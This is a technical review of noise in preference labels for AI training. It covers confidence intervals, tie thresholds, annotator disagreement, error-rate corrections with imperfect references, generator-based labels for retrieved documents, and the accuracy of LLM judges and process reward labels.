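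The bootstrap accounts for the correlation between pairs from the same question without estimating it separately. The developer draws 100 questions with replacement from the 100 in the sample, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The developer includes all the pairs from each drawn question, recalculates every statistic, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each statistic gives its confidence interval. If some questions share source documents, the developer should group those questions together and draw whole groups instead of single questions.

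Votes from several judges on the same pair are not independent evidence if the judges' errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, vote on pairs from RewardBench 2. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so ten votes carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. They then drew many samples of 100 pairs from one category and tested whether the judges favoured the reference choice. A test that treated each vote as an independent observation found a significant result in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that used the pair as the unit of analysis.

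### Setting a tie threshold

For a proxy that gives decimal scores, Deutsch and colleagues choose the tie threshold by a search they call "tie calibration". The search tries every margin in the data as the threshold, treats smaller margins as ties, and keeps the threshold with the highest three-way accuracy.

Suppose a proxy has margins of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 on five pairs. The reference labels the first and third pairs as ties, reverses the proxy's order on the second, and agrees with the proxy on the last two.

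| Largest margin treated as a tie | Correct verdicts | Reversed, among pairs both order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.4 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.9 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 |

The best threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.9. Minimizing the reversal rate would allow a threshold of 0.2, which only turns a reversed pair into a missed preference. For this reason, Deutsch and colleagues warn against calibrating on a statistic that ignores ties. A developer who mainly wants clean training pairs could instead maximize the precision of ordered pairs, as long as enough pairs remain.

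Thresholds do not transfer well between proxies or datasets. On the English-German data, the best threshold was 0.04 for Metric-X and 4 for the GPT-4 judge, each on its own scale. For one metric, using a threshold chosen on the previous year's English-German data changed accuracy by only about 2%. The same approach worked badly for Chinese to English, probably because the share of tied pairs had risen from 23% to 41% between the two years. Deutsch and colleagues choose thresholds on the same data they use to compare metrics, which they defend as fair because every metric gets the same help. To estimate the error rate of a training set, it is safer to choose the threshold on some questions and measure errors on others, because the search for a threshold will otherwise fit chance patterns in the sample.

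A threshold also produces ties that do not sort the items into groups. If margins of up to 1 count as ties, scores of 1 and 2 are tied, and so are 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 are not. This does no harm when the developer uses separate pairs, but it matters for a method that needs a single ranking of all the items.

### Reporting disagreement by margin

Even with a good threshold, a single error rate mixes easy pairs with close ones. *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the error rate can differ between the two. AI agents rebuilt 1,000 scientific figures as editable slides, and a GPT-5.4 judge scored each slide out of 100. People then compared pairs of slides made from the same figure. The table covers 2,990 comparisons in which the person chose a winner.

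| Judge's margin, in points | Comparisons (one scoring run) | Agreement, one scoring run | Agreement, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 306 | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 | 610 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 | 816 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The judge did no better than guessing when scores differed by less than two points. A slide's score also varied by about three points between runs, so Fan and colleagues treat such margins as ties. Repeated scoring is a second way to choose a threshold without reference labels, but it finds only differences too small for the judge to reproduce, and a reproducible difference can still be wrong.

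Overall agreement in one run was 72%, but that figure depends on how the pairs were distributed across margin bands. With the same judge, agreement would be only about 52% on a training set split evenly between the two lowest bands. The proxy's margin is available for every training pair, so a developer can measure the error rate in each band on a small sample and weight each rate by the band's share of the full dataset. This works better than applying one overall rate, as long as the sample and the training set contain similar kinds of questions.

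A wide margin offers less protection when the proxy measures something different from what people value. The ReFigBench judge gave up to 25 points for how easily a person could edit the slide, while people mostly rewarded its appearance. In two of the five combinations of model and software that the agents used, the judge and the people disagreed about which way of building slides was better.

### Who supplies the reference

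People who supply reference labels also disagree with one another. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much these labels depend on whom the developer hires. It used MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each pair on a five-point scale.

The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs, so the expert verdict often depended on the rule for settling a split. The share of pairs on which experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners ranged from 2.5%, when every split counted as a tie, to 29.8%, when splits were settled by a fixed order of verdicts that put "A better" first.

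Jha avoids the choice in the main analysis by using only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner. The 2,885 pairs are probably easier than average, so Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum. A second dataset gave similar results. On 246 sets of answers that its creators and recruited experts had each labelled unanimously, 30.5% of verdicts differed and 8.5% were reversed.

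Disagreement did not fall as the gap between the two models widened. Jha divided the full set of pairs into thirds by the gap in the models' overall quality, and the two groups' verdicts differed on 48%, 50% and 51% of pairs, from the narrowest gap to the widest. This is compatible with the ReFigBench result because the ReFigBench margin compares two particular slides, whereas Jha's compares the models that wrote the answers. A much better model can still write an answer that is only slightly better, or worse, on a given question.

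These disagreements did not show when Jha ranked the six models by win rate. Experts and crowdworkers produced the same ranking (a tau of 1.00) because the disagreements largely cancelled out in the averages. The models were also far enough apart to keep their ranks, though this was partly luck, since at least one model changed rank in 28% of bootstrap samples. Jha estimates that this chance would rise to 86% with ten models spread over the same range. A stable ranking of models is therefore poor evidence that the individual labels used in training are reliable.

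The choice of human labelers also affects how accurate a judge appears. All three language models that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The models' own inconsistency was larger than this gap, as they reversed their preference in 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. In one test, a judge agreed with itself on just 47% of pairs when only the output format changed, from a structured object to a single digit.

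### When the reference is wrong

Expert labels are often the best reference available, but they contain many errors. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreement between experts of up to 25% in medical research and about 30% in the interpretation of satellite images. Some of the disagreement between a proxy and expert labels therefore comes from errors in the expert labels.

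Suppose every pair has a true order, the proxy errs with probability e₁ and the reference with probability e₂, and the errors are independent. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

Solving for the proxy's error rate gives

e₁ = (disagreement − e₂) / (1 − 2e₂)

If the proxy and the reference disagree on 26% of pairs and the reference is wrong on 10%, the proxy is wrong on (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 20%. As the reference's error rate approaches 50%, the denominator approaches zero, so small errors in the measured disagreement produce large errors in the estimate.

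A second labeller makes it possible to estimate the reference's error rate. If two people are equally accurate and err independently, a disagreement rate of 18% means each errs on 10% of pairs. The ReFigBench annotators agreed with each other only 59% of the time. If that figure leaves out ties, as the judge's 72% does, the same calculation gives each annotator an error rate of about 29%. A judge that made no mistakes would then agree with a single annotator on only 71% of pairs, so the judge's 72% could be close to the highest agreement possible with such a reference.

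Other work uses similar corrections for labels that mark single answers right or wrong. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures accuracy against a language model's labels, then adjusts it by how often those labels match human ones (97.5% on 3,212 samples). *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) allows the human labeller's error rate to differ between correct and wrong answers. Both corrections require the errors to be independent.

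**Shared errors.** The independence assumption fails when the proxy and the reference tend to be wrong about the same pairs, perhaps because those pairs are hard or because both favour longer answers. Let s be the share of pairs on which both are wrong. They agree on those pairs, so the disagreement is only e₁ + e₂ − 2s, and the proxy's error rate is

e₁ = disagreement − e₂ + 2s

| Pairs on which both are wrong (s) | Proxy's true error rate, if disagreement is 26% and e₂ is 10% |
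|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 2% (independent errors) | 20% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% (every reference error is shared) | 36% |

The same measurements are therefore compatible with any error rate from 16% to 36%. The two sets of labels alone cannot show which rate is correct, because a pair mislabelled in both sets counts as agreement.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they check a new test against an imperfect one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports simulations in which all the correction methods performed poorly when errors were correlated. In one scenario, the test is right 80% of the time, the reference is right 90% of the time, and their errors have a covariance of 0.05. By the formulas above, both are wrong on 7% of cases, instead of the 2% expected if their errors were independent, so they disagree on only 16%. The correction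 then gives an error rate of 7.5% for the test, which is further from the true rate of 20% than the uncorrected 16%. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a correlation of 0.4 makes a test that detects 80% of infections appear to detect 96%.

Strong language models share errors to a similar degree. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Suppose one such model is the proxy and another is the reference, and each errs on 8% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.56, they disagree on about 6.5% of pairs, and the correction that assumes independent errors gives the proxy an impossible error rate of −2%.

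Choosing a judge from another company does not solve this, since the correlation between frontier models from different companies (0.42) was about the same as among three Google models (0.40). The correlation between frontier models and small open models was only 0.07, but the small models were right on just 66% of pairs, so the correction would divide by 0.32 and roughly triple the sampling error. A reference that doesn't rely on a model's judgement, such as running code or checking a proof, is more likely to make different mistakes.

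When no such check exists, disagreement with a second model can still locate some doubtful labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) studied a dataset in which one language model wrote short messages to fit given answers. The same model then labelled the messages without seeing the intended answers, and Khan and Misri kept only the messages whose label matched the intended answer. This filter cannot remove an error that the model makes both times. A model from another family later disagreed with 37 of 1,065 test labels, or 3.5%. Classifiers trained on the data contradicted the original label on 40% of those 37 items and 12% of the rest, which suggests the second model had found labels that were wrong or at least unclear. The 3.5% does not include errors that both models share.

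A small random sample of trustworthy labels can correct an average without any assumption about independence. *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) does this for judges that score RAG systems, using prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, with about 150 or more human labels. Suppose a judge marks 70% of 10,000 answers as correct. People also check a random sample of 150 of these answers, and they mark 66% as correct where the judge marks 72%. The judge's figure is 6 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 64%, with a confidence interval that reflects the size of both sets. The human labels still have to be right, and the method corrects only the average, without identifying which of the 10,000 labels are wrong.

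## Pairs of retrieved documents: answer quality against relevance rankings

When a generator answers a question from a document, the quality of the answer can serve as a label on that document. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a question with a known answer and retrieve candidate documents for it.
2. Prepare the inputs to compare. Each input is a single document or a set of documents in a particular order.
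3. Have the generator answer the question from each input, with the same instructions every time.
4. Score each answer, either by comparing its text with the known answer or by asking a judge.
5. Mark the input with the better answer as chosen and the other as rejected. If the scores are equal, the pair is a tie.

These labels often disagree with a relevance ranking, partly by chance and partly for reasons that repeating the procedure cannot remove.

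### Four systems that learn from answers

Fan and colleagues built PRISM, a dataset of comparisons between ordered sets of documents, to train their reranker Rank4Gen. Ten candidate documents allow nearly 10 million ordered selections, so the team tests only about 13 per question and generator. Some contain only the documents that the source dataset marks as supporting the answer, with one set for each possible order. The others add distractors and use up to six fixed patterns, such as putting the supporting documents first or last.

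Each of seven generators answers the question from each set of documents. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then receives the known answer and all of one generator's answers to the question. It ranks the answers by their reasoning and final answer, and marks each one right or wrong. A consistency filter checks the right-or-wrong labels by comparing each answer's text with the known answer. The best-ranked set becomes the chosen item, and the worst-ranked set becomes the rejected one.

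PRISM has 141,531 questions and 990,717 pairs, one for each question and generator, so ties can't have been discarded. If a generator answers correctly from every order of the supporting documents, the developers use randomly drawn distractors as the rejected option. The label then comes from the source dataset's relevance annotations, not from a difference between answers. For example, a generator that has memorized when the Golden Gate Bridge opened would still produce a pair that ranks the bridge's history above random documents.

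DPA-RAG, the system of Dong and colleagues, puts documents in order with a mix of two scores:

preference score = a × generator's score + (1 − a) × retriever's similarity score

The second term is meant to reduce the bias of relying on the generator alone. Suppose the generator scores documents A and B at 0.6 and 0.8, and the retriever scores them at 0.9 and 0.5. With a = 0.5, A ranks higher, with a combined score of 0.75 against 0.65. With a = 0.8, B ranks higher, with 0.74 against 0.66. Comparing these labels with the retriever's ranking would overstate the agreement between the generator and the retriever, because the labels are computed partly from the retriever's scores.

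RRPO, a method from Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, uses the answer's score as a reward instead of storing pairs. The reranker picks documents one at a time, and after each pick the generator answers from all the documents picked so far. The reward is the sum of three parts:

- exact match, which is 1 if the answer is identical to the known answer and 0 otherwise
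- F1, which gives partial credit for shared words
- a hit score, which is 1 if the known answer appears anywhere in the reply and −1 if it does not

The method compares these rewards with those the original reranker's top documents would have received, so training is still based on a comparison between two sets of documents.

*RAG-DDR* (Li, Mei and colleagues, 2025) trains a filter that keeps or discards each document. The document that leads to the highest-scoring answer becomes an example to keep, and the one that leads to the lowest-scoring answer becomes an example to discard. Because these labels are relative, the filter learns to discard the least helpful document even if every document helps.

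### Sampling error

Most generators choose their words partly at random, so the same document can lead to a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Suppose the generator succeeds 70% of the time with document A and 50% of the time with document B. With one answer from each, there are three outcomes:

- Only A succeeds, which gives the right order: 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%
- Only B succeeds, which reverses the pair: 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%
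- Both succeed or both fail, which gives a tie: 35% + 15% = 50%

If the developer discards the ties, 30% of the remaining pairs are reversed. The table repeats the calculation for eight answers per document under two rules. The first prefers the document with more successes, and the second requires a lead of at least three. The last column shows how often each rule produces a false preference between two documents that both succeed 60% of the time.

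| Rule | Right order | Reversed | Tie | Reversed, among ordered pairs | Invented preference between equal documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer each | 35% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 48% |
| Eight answers each, any lead | 72% | 14% | 14% | 16% | 80% |
| Eight answers each, lead of three or more | 32% | 2% | 66% | 5% | 20% |

Using eight answers nearly halves the noise rate, mostly by turning ties into correct labels, but barely reduces the number of reversed pairs. It also makes ties between equal documents much less likely, so the share of invented preferences rises from 48% to 80%. Requiring a clear lead solves both problems but leaves only about a third of the pairs.

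Picking the best and worst of many inputs creates a similar problem. If 13 equally good sets each led to a correct answer 60% of the time, independently of one another, at least one would succeed and at least one would fail in 99.9% of cases. The developer could then almost always form a preference pair, even though neither set in it was better than the other.

Repeated sampling is also expensive. PRISM already required about 12.5 million answers, and eight per set would have meant 100 million.

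A developer can remove the randomness by making the generator always choose its most probable next word, as Wu and colleagues do. The label is then the same every time, but it still depends on a single answer, which a different prompt might change. When Wu and colleagues tried three prompts with the same reranker and generator, the average F1 score on one benchmark ranged from 38.2 to 41.2.

### Causes that repetition cannot remove

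One cause is the generator's memory, which produced the tie in the bridge example. But retrieved text can also override that memory. Li and colleagues took questions that two generators had answered correctly without documents, then supplied retrieved text. Between 20% and 39% of the answers became wrong, depending on the generator and the dataset.

Some irrelevant documents reduce answer accuracy more than others. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, measured how distracting a passage is by supplying it as the only passage and recording the probability that the generator answers instead of declining. They then placed one relevant passage among four irrelevant ones. In all six models they tested, accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower with strong distractors than with weak ones. Standard relevance measures score both cases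 equally. A label based on answers would rank a weak distractor above a strong one, while a relevance ranking that treats both as irrelevant would tie them.

The position of a passage also affects answer quality. Trappolini and colleagues moved one relevant passage through a list of irrelevant ones and found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was most accurate when the passage was near the beginning or the end. In *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025) reversed the order of 15 retrieved passages, putting the most relevant last. Averaged over 6,980 queries, the passages improved the answer score by 9.2% in the original order and 6.1% in reverse. When a developer compares sets of documents, a good document can therefore end up in the rejected set because it was badly placed.

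Testing each document alone avoids position effects but undervalues documents that help only in combination. Suppose a user asks how old the chief engineer of the Golden Gate Bridge was when it opened. One document names Joseph Strauss and gives the opening year, 1937. Another gives Strauss's birth year, 1870. The generator needs both to work out that he was 67, so each may appear useless by itself. PRISM tests the supporting documents together, which avoids this mistake but cannot show which documents the generator needs.

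The last cause is strict answer matching. If the known answer is "1937", a reply of "1937" gets the full RRPO reward of 3. A reply of "in 1937" gets 1.67, because it fails the exact match and has an F1 of 0.67. The document behind the shorter reply is therefore preferred, although both replies are correct. Different scoring rules can also favour different rerankers. On the SimpleQA benchmark, one of the generators in Fan and colleagues' tests had fewer exact matches with Rank4Gen than with a relevance-trained selector (34.9% against 36.0%) but a higher F1 (55.8 against 55.2). A judge that knows the correct answer can accept different wordings, but the PRISM judge also scores reasoning, so it may still rank one correct answer above another.

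### How well relevance predicts answer quality

*Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi, 2024) proposed eRAG, a method for evaluating retrievers that was an early test of this question. The generator answers from each retrieved document separately, and the score of that answer becomes the document's label. The average label over a query's 50 documents is then used to predict how well the generator will do when it reads all 50 together. The table compares eRAG's labels with other kinds, using Kendall's tau between the prediction and the actual result.

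| Source of the document labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER (fact-checking) | Wizard of Wikipedia (dialogue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's answer from the document alone (eRAG) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Document contains the known answer | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Benchmark's annotated source pages | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Relevance judged by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

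Salemi concludes that the best way to evaluate retrieved documents is with the generator that uses them. The figures probably overstate the gap between the eRAG labels and the relevance annotations. The annotations mark whole Wikipedia articles, and the test counted every passage in a marked article as relevant, even one that had nothing to do with the question. The eRAG labels also had an advantage because the same generator produced both the labels and the results they were meant to predict. Even so, tau stayed below 0.6, and it fell as the number of documents grew. Labels on single documents cannot capture how documents work together. The generator had only 60 million parameters, so the exact values may not hold for current models.

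Tian and colleagues used better relevance labels. Their main test covered 97 queries for which people had graded many passages. Llama 3 8B answered each query with and without retrieved passages, and the researchers measured the passages' utility as the relative change in the answer's score. Utility had a small positive correlation with the relevance of the retrieved list. The correlation weakened as the list grew longer, as it had for eRAG.

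The relationship is much clearer in the averages. Relevant passages alone improved answer scores by 10% to 16%, while irrelevant ones changed them by between −4% and +1%. In this test, some highly relevant lists brought little benefit, but Tian and colleagues found no irrelevant list that brought a large gain.

Tian and colleagues had no reference answers, so they scored each answer by its similarity to the closest relevant passage. This favours relevance, because a generator that copied from a relevant passage would score well whether or not it answered the question. The correlation between relevance and true answer quality could therefore be even weaker than the one they measured.

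### What training on answer quality achieves

Better prediction of answer quality does not guarantee better training data. Wu and colleagues applied RRPO to four rerankers, which then chose documents for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator. The table shows the percentage-point changes in exact match and F1.

| Reranker | HotpotQA, exact match | HotpotQA, F1 | AmbigNQ, exact match | AmbigNQ, F1 |
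|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte | +1.79 | +1.99 | +1.05 | +1.12 |
| jina | +1.17 | +1.51 | +0.59 | +0.67 |
| qwen3 | +1.40 | +2.02 | +1.35 | +2.30 |
| bge | +0.06 | +0.30 | +1.00 | +0.86 |

Every change is positive, but the smallest is negligible. Across repeated training runs, the gte reranker's exact-match scores on HotpotQA had a standard deviation of 0.09 points, which is larger than bge's gain. On another benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, the trained gte reranker gained 0.8 points in exact match when the generator read five documents but lost 0.1 when it read three.

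Wu and colleagues did not compare answer-based training with fine-tuning a reranker on relevance labels for the same questions, because the retrieved passages had no such labels. Some of the gain may come just from extra training on these kinds of questions.

RAG-DDR produced even smaller gains from the documents. When Li and colleagues trained only the filter, results on six tasks with two generators changed by −0.2 to +1.6 points. Training only the generator to use the documents better added 2.2 to 11.6 points.

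Rank4Gen offers a more direct comparison, since Fan and colleagues also trained a document selector on relevance labels for the same questions. Rank4Gen had a higher average F1 than this selector for six of the seven generators, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. For gpt-oss-20b, its average was 5 points lower, with losses of about 9 points on each of two Chinese benchmarks. This drop is hard to explain if generator labels simply capture what each generator needs, because gpt-oss-20b was one of the seven generators that produced the labels.

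Some of Rank4Gen's advantage comes from its output format, which normally repeats the first 100 characters of each selected document. When Rank4Gen gave only document numbers, it scored 0.2 to 0.3 points below the relevance-trained selector for three of the four generators tested, and 1.2 points above it for the fourth. The preference pairs still seem to help, because adding the DPO stage raised F1 by 1.4 to 2.2 points with the format unchanged.

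The largest comparison of label sources concerns retrievers instead of rerankers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*, trained the same retriever on three sets of labels for about 500,000 search queries:

- **Human relevance labels**, which mark about one passage per query.
- **Utility judgements by a language model.** A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model selects relevant passages, writes a provisional answer from them, and then selects the passages that are useful for producing that answer. It never sees the correct answer.
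- **Labels from a downstream answer.** These follow an earlier method called REPLUG, which scores a passage by how probable the known answer becomes once the generator has read it. This measures the generator's response to the passage without having it write anything.

The first two columns of results use mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a good passage always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. The last column measures how closely the wording of Llama 3.1 8B's answers matched that of human answers when the model was given only the top passage.

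| Training labels | Ranking score, human reference | Ranking score, GPT-4o-mini reference | Answer quality (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human relevance | 38.6 | 83.7 | 35.7 |
| Utility judgement | 35.3 | 87.5 | 34.7 |
| Probability of the known answer | 33.8 | 75.7 | 33.8 |

Human relevance labels led to the best answers, ahead of both methods designed to capture a document's usefulness to a generator. The labels closest to a generator's actual behaviour did worst. This is evidence against assuming that measuring usefulness more directly produces better training labels.

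Training on human labels gives higher ranking scores when people define a good passage, but training on utility judgements does when GPT-4o-mini defines it. The GPT-4o-mini reference is not neutral, because the model received the same kind of utility prompt that had produced the training labels. The human reference, however, probably misses some good passages. People marked about one passage per query as relevant, while the Qwen model selected an average of 2.9 as useful, and people had marked only 29.5% of those.

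The order also changed on 14 unfamiliar search collections, covering subjects such as medicine and finance, where the retriever trained on utility judgements ranked documents better than the one trained on human labels. The retriever trained on REPLUG labels again did worst. Zhang and colleagues also found that utility judgements and human labels can complement each other. Training on utility judgements first and then on a random 20% of the human labels brought the ranking score to 38.2, almost equal to training on the full human set. Using all the human labels in the second stage raised it to 39.3.

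### Is relevance or utility the reference?

If a generator's label and a relevance ranking put a pair in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong about the quality the developer wants. The argument for treating relevance as the reference has four steps:

1. Relevance depends on the query and the document, so it stays the same when the generator changes.
2. Developers should train retrieval systems towards a stable goal, because they often replace generators and because people may want to read the documents too.
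3. A generator's answer also depends on its memory, the position of the documents, the scoring rule and chance.
4. Therefore, a generator label that contradicts the relevance ranking is noise.

The argument for utility starts from the purpose of RAG:

1. The generator reads the documents, and the user receives its answer.
2. A document therefore matters only through its effect on that answer.
3. Relevance predicts this effect poorly, while running the generator measures it directly.
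4. Therefore, a relevance ranking that contradicts the generator label is the noisy proxy.

Each argument depends mainly on its second step, which measurement cannot settle. A company that uses one generator and shows users only the answers has good reason to aim for utility, but a legal search service whose users read the cited documents does not, because a document can be valuable to them even if the generator could have supplied the same information without it.

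Human relevance judgements and answer quality both produce some wrong labels. Human relevance labels stay the same when the generator changes, but they omit many good passages. Running a generator measures directly how useful a passage is, but a single answer is an imprecise measure, and a strict scoring rule can distort the result.

| What produced the generator label | Relevance is the reference | Utility is the reference |
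|---|---|---|
| A lucky answer reverses the pair | Wrong | Wrong |
| Strict matching rejects a correct answer | Wrong | Wrong |
| Memory makes both answers correct, so the pair is tied | Wrong: missed preference | Correct |
| One irrelevant document misleads the generator more than another | Wrong: invented preference | Correct |

Reducing the errors in the first two rows is worthwhile whatever the goal. How to treat the last two rows depends on whether the developer wants relevance or utility. If the developer wants utility, counting all four rows as noise against a relevance ranking would overstate how unreliable the labels are.

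### Replacing the generator

The two positions imply different results when a developer changes the generator. If generator labels are noisy measurements of relevance, their useful part should carry over to any generator, and labels from a more capable generator should be better for all of them. If a document's utility differs substantially between generators, each generator should do best with labels from its own answers, and some of the gain should disappear after a switch.

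Wu and colleagues trained the gte reranker with answers from either a 3-billion- or a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, then tested it with generators of three sizes. The table shows exact-match scores on HotpotQA.

| Generator that answers | Reranker before RRPO | Trained with the 3B model's answers | Trained with the 7B model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.59 | 23.36 | 23.66 |
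| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.24 | 29.47 | 30.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.83 | 33.09 | 33.26 |

Supervision from the weaker model helped all three generators, providing about 70% to 90% of the gain from the stronger one. The 3B model scored 0.3 points higher with a reranker trained on the 7B model's answers than with one trained on its own. The difference is small and the models belong to one family, but it goes against the idea that every generator needs its own labels. Wu and colleagues also report gains for other families, including Llama, GLM and GPT-4o, without retraining the reranker.

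These results suggest that generators largely agree about which documents help, but they don't show that the documents help because they are relevant. The rerankers had already learned to rank by relevance, and training on answers still improved them. A passage that states the answer plainly may help almost any generator more than an equally relevant one that mentions it partway through a long history. Neither argument considers that a document's usefulness could carry over from one generator to another without being the same as its relevance.

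Fan and colleagues argue that generators differ, but their evidence is mixed. In the PRISM data, the generators differed most in how often the judge preferred their sets overall, and less in which arrangements worked best for them. The first difference could mean that some generators answer correctly more often. They also tested Rank4Gen with two generators that had supplied no labels. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, telling Rank4Gen which generator it was serving raised F1 from 49.0 to 50.9 for Ministral-3-14B and left it at 63.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Rank4Gen therefore achieved most of its performance without any information about the generator. The test compared these results with answers written without documents, not with a relevance-trained selector, so it does not show which kind of label transfers better.

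Training a generator can also change which documents help it. When Li and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B retrieved text, it got wrong 20% of the Natural Questions items it could answer without that text. After two rounds of RAG-DDR training, the figure was 11%. Labels collected before the training would therefore still mark some documents as harmful that no longer misled the model.

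## Pairs of answers: judged quality against true correctness

When both items in a pair are answers to a question with a known solution, correctness can serve as the reference. If a judge picks the wrong answer over the correct one, the pair's label is reversed, however clear or detailed the wrong answer is. The share of reversed pairs depends on the judge and on how the researchers chose the pairs.

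### Judges on misleading and ordinary pairs

The adversarial part of LLMBar, a test for judges, consists of pairs in which the worse answer looks better, often because it is longer or more polished. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, ran 50 open-weight judges on these pairs, showing each judge the answers in both orders and averaging the two results. On average, the judges agreed with the human labels on 45.6% of pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

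Accuracy was slightly higher without the averaging, at 48.3%. Averaging cancels choices based on position, which are right about half the time. The remaining choices largely reflect a preference for long answers, which is usually wrong on these pairs. Correcting for position bias can therefore make labels worse if another bias is stronger.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained a probe, which is a small classifier, on a judge's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). Trained with human labels from the same benchmark, the probe picked the better answer in 84.6% of pairs. Some of this accuracy may come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer is right in 79.9% of pairs. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe was still right in 68.6% of pairs, compared with 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels.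 The activations therefore contain information about quality that the verdicts do not reflect, although this does not show that the judges use it.

The probe's labels also worked better than the judge's verdicts for training. A small policy trained with DPO on the judge's verdicts chose the better answer in 46.3% of held-out LLMBar pairs, in a test of only 80 pairs. The same policy reached 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels and 82.5% when trained on human labels. On the less misleading RewardBench 2 pairs, the probe's labels added 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

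The pairs behind the 45.6% figure were chosen to mislead, so it does not imply a typical noise rate of 54%. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on LLMBar's easy pairs. The table compares the judges' average accuracy on several benchmarks with that of a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Judges, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
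| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |

JudgeBench comes closest to ordinary pairs with checkable answers. Each pair has one right answer and one wrong answer, and length barely indicates which is right. The judges did only slightly better than guessing, and the probe hardly helped here. Even so, their error rate is not a typical noise rate, because the questions are difficult and many of the 50 judges are small. The frontier models in Hossain and colleagues' study were right on more than 90% of the RewardBench 2 pairs it used.

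A judge that receives the correct answer has an easier task because it only has to compare two answers instead of solving the problem. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a GPT-5 judge marked answers to exam questions with whole-number solutions. It agreed with exact matching on 99.3% of about 70,000 answers, and was too lenient on 0.5% and too strict on 0.2%. These figures exclude the quarter of answers from which the matching program could not extract a final number, which may be harder to mark.

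### Step labels from later success

A correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, so some developers label each step of a solution. They use the labels to train a process reward model, which scores steps instead of whole answers. Human step labels are expensive, and a common substitute works as follows:

1. Cut the solution off after the step in question.
2. Have a model write several continuations from that point, often eight.
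3. Compare their final answers with the known answer.
4. Mark the step as good if at least one continuation is right, or record the share that are right.

Two alternative next steps can then form a preference pair, with the more successful one as the chosen item.

These labels can err in both directions. Suppose a step in calculating 17 × 6 + 5 gives 17 × 6 as 112. A continuation may recheck the product, correct it to 102 and reach the right total of 107, so the wrong step is labelled good. On a hard problem, a correct first step may be labelled bad because the model cannot finish the solution.

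A step gets a good label if at least one continuation from it succeeds, so sampling more continuations mislabels fewer correct steps as bad but more incorrect steps as good. The table shows how often a step gets a good label under this rule.

| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Good label, 8 continuations | Good label, 32 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 20% | 83% | 99.9% |

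If the model can finish from a correct step only 5% of the time, that step is wrongly labelled bad in 66% of cases with eight continuations and 19% with 32. But if the model recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, going from eight to 32 continuations raises the chance that the step is wrongly labelled good from 34% to 81%.

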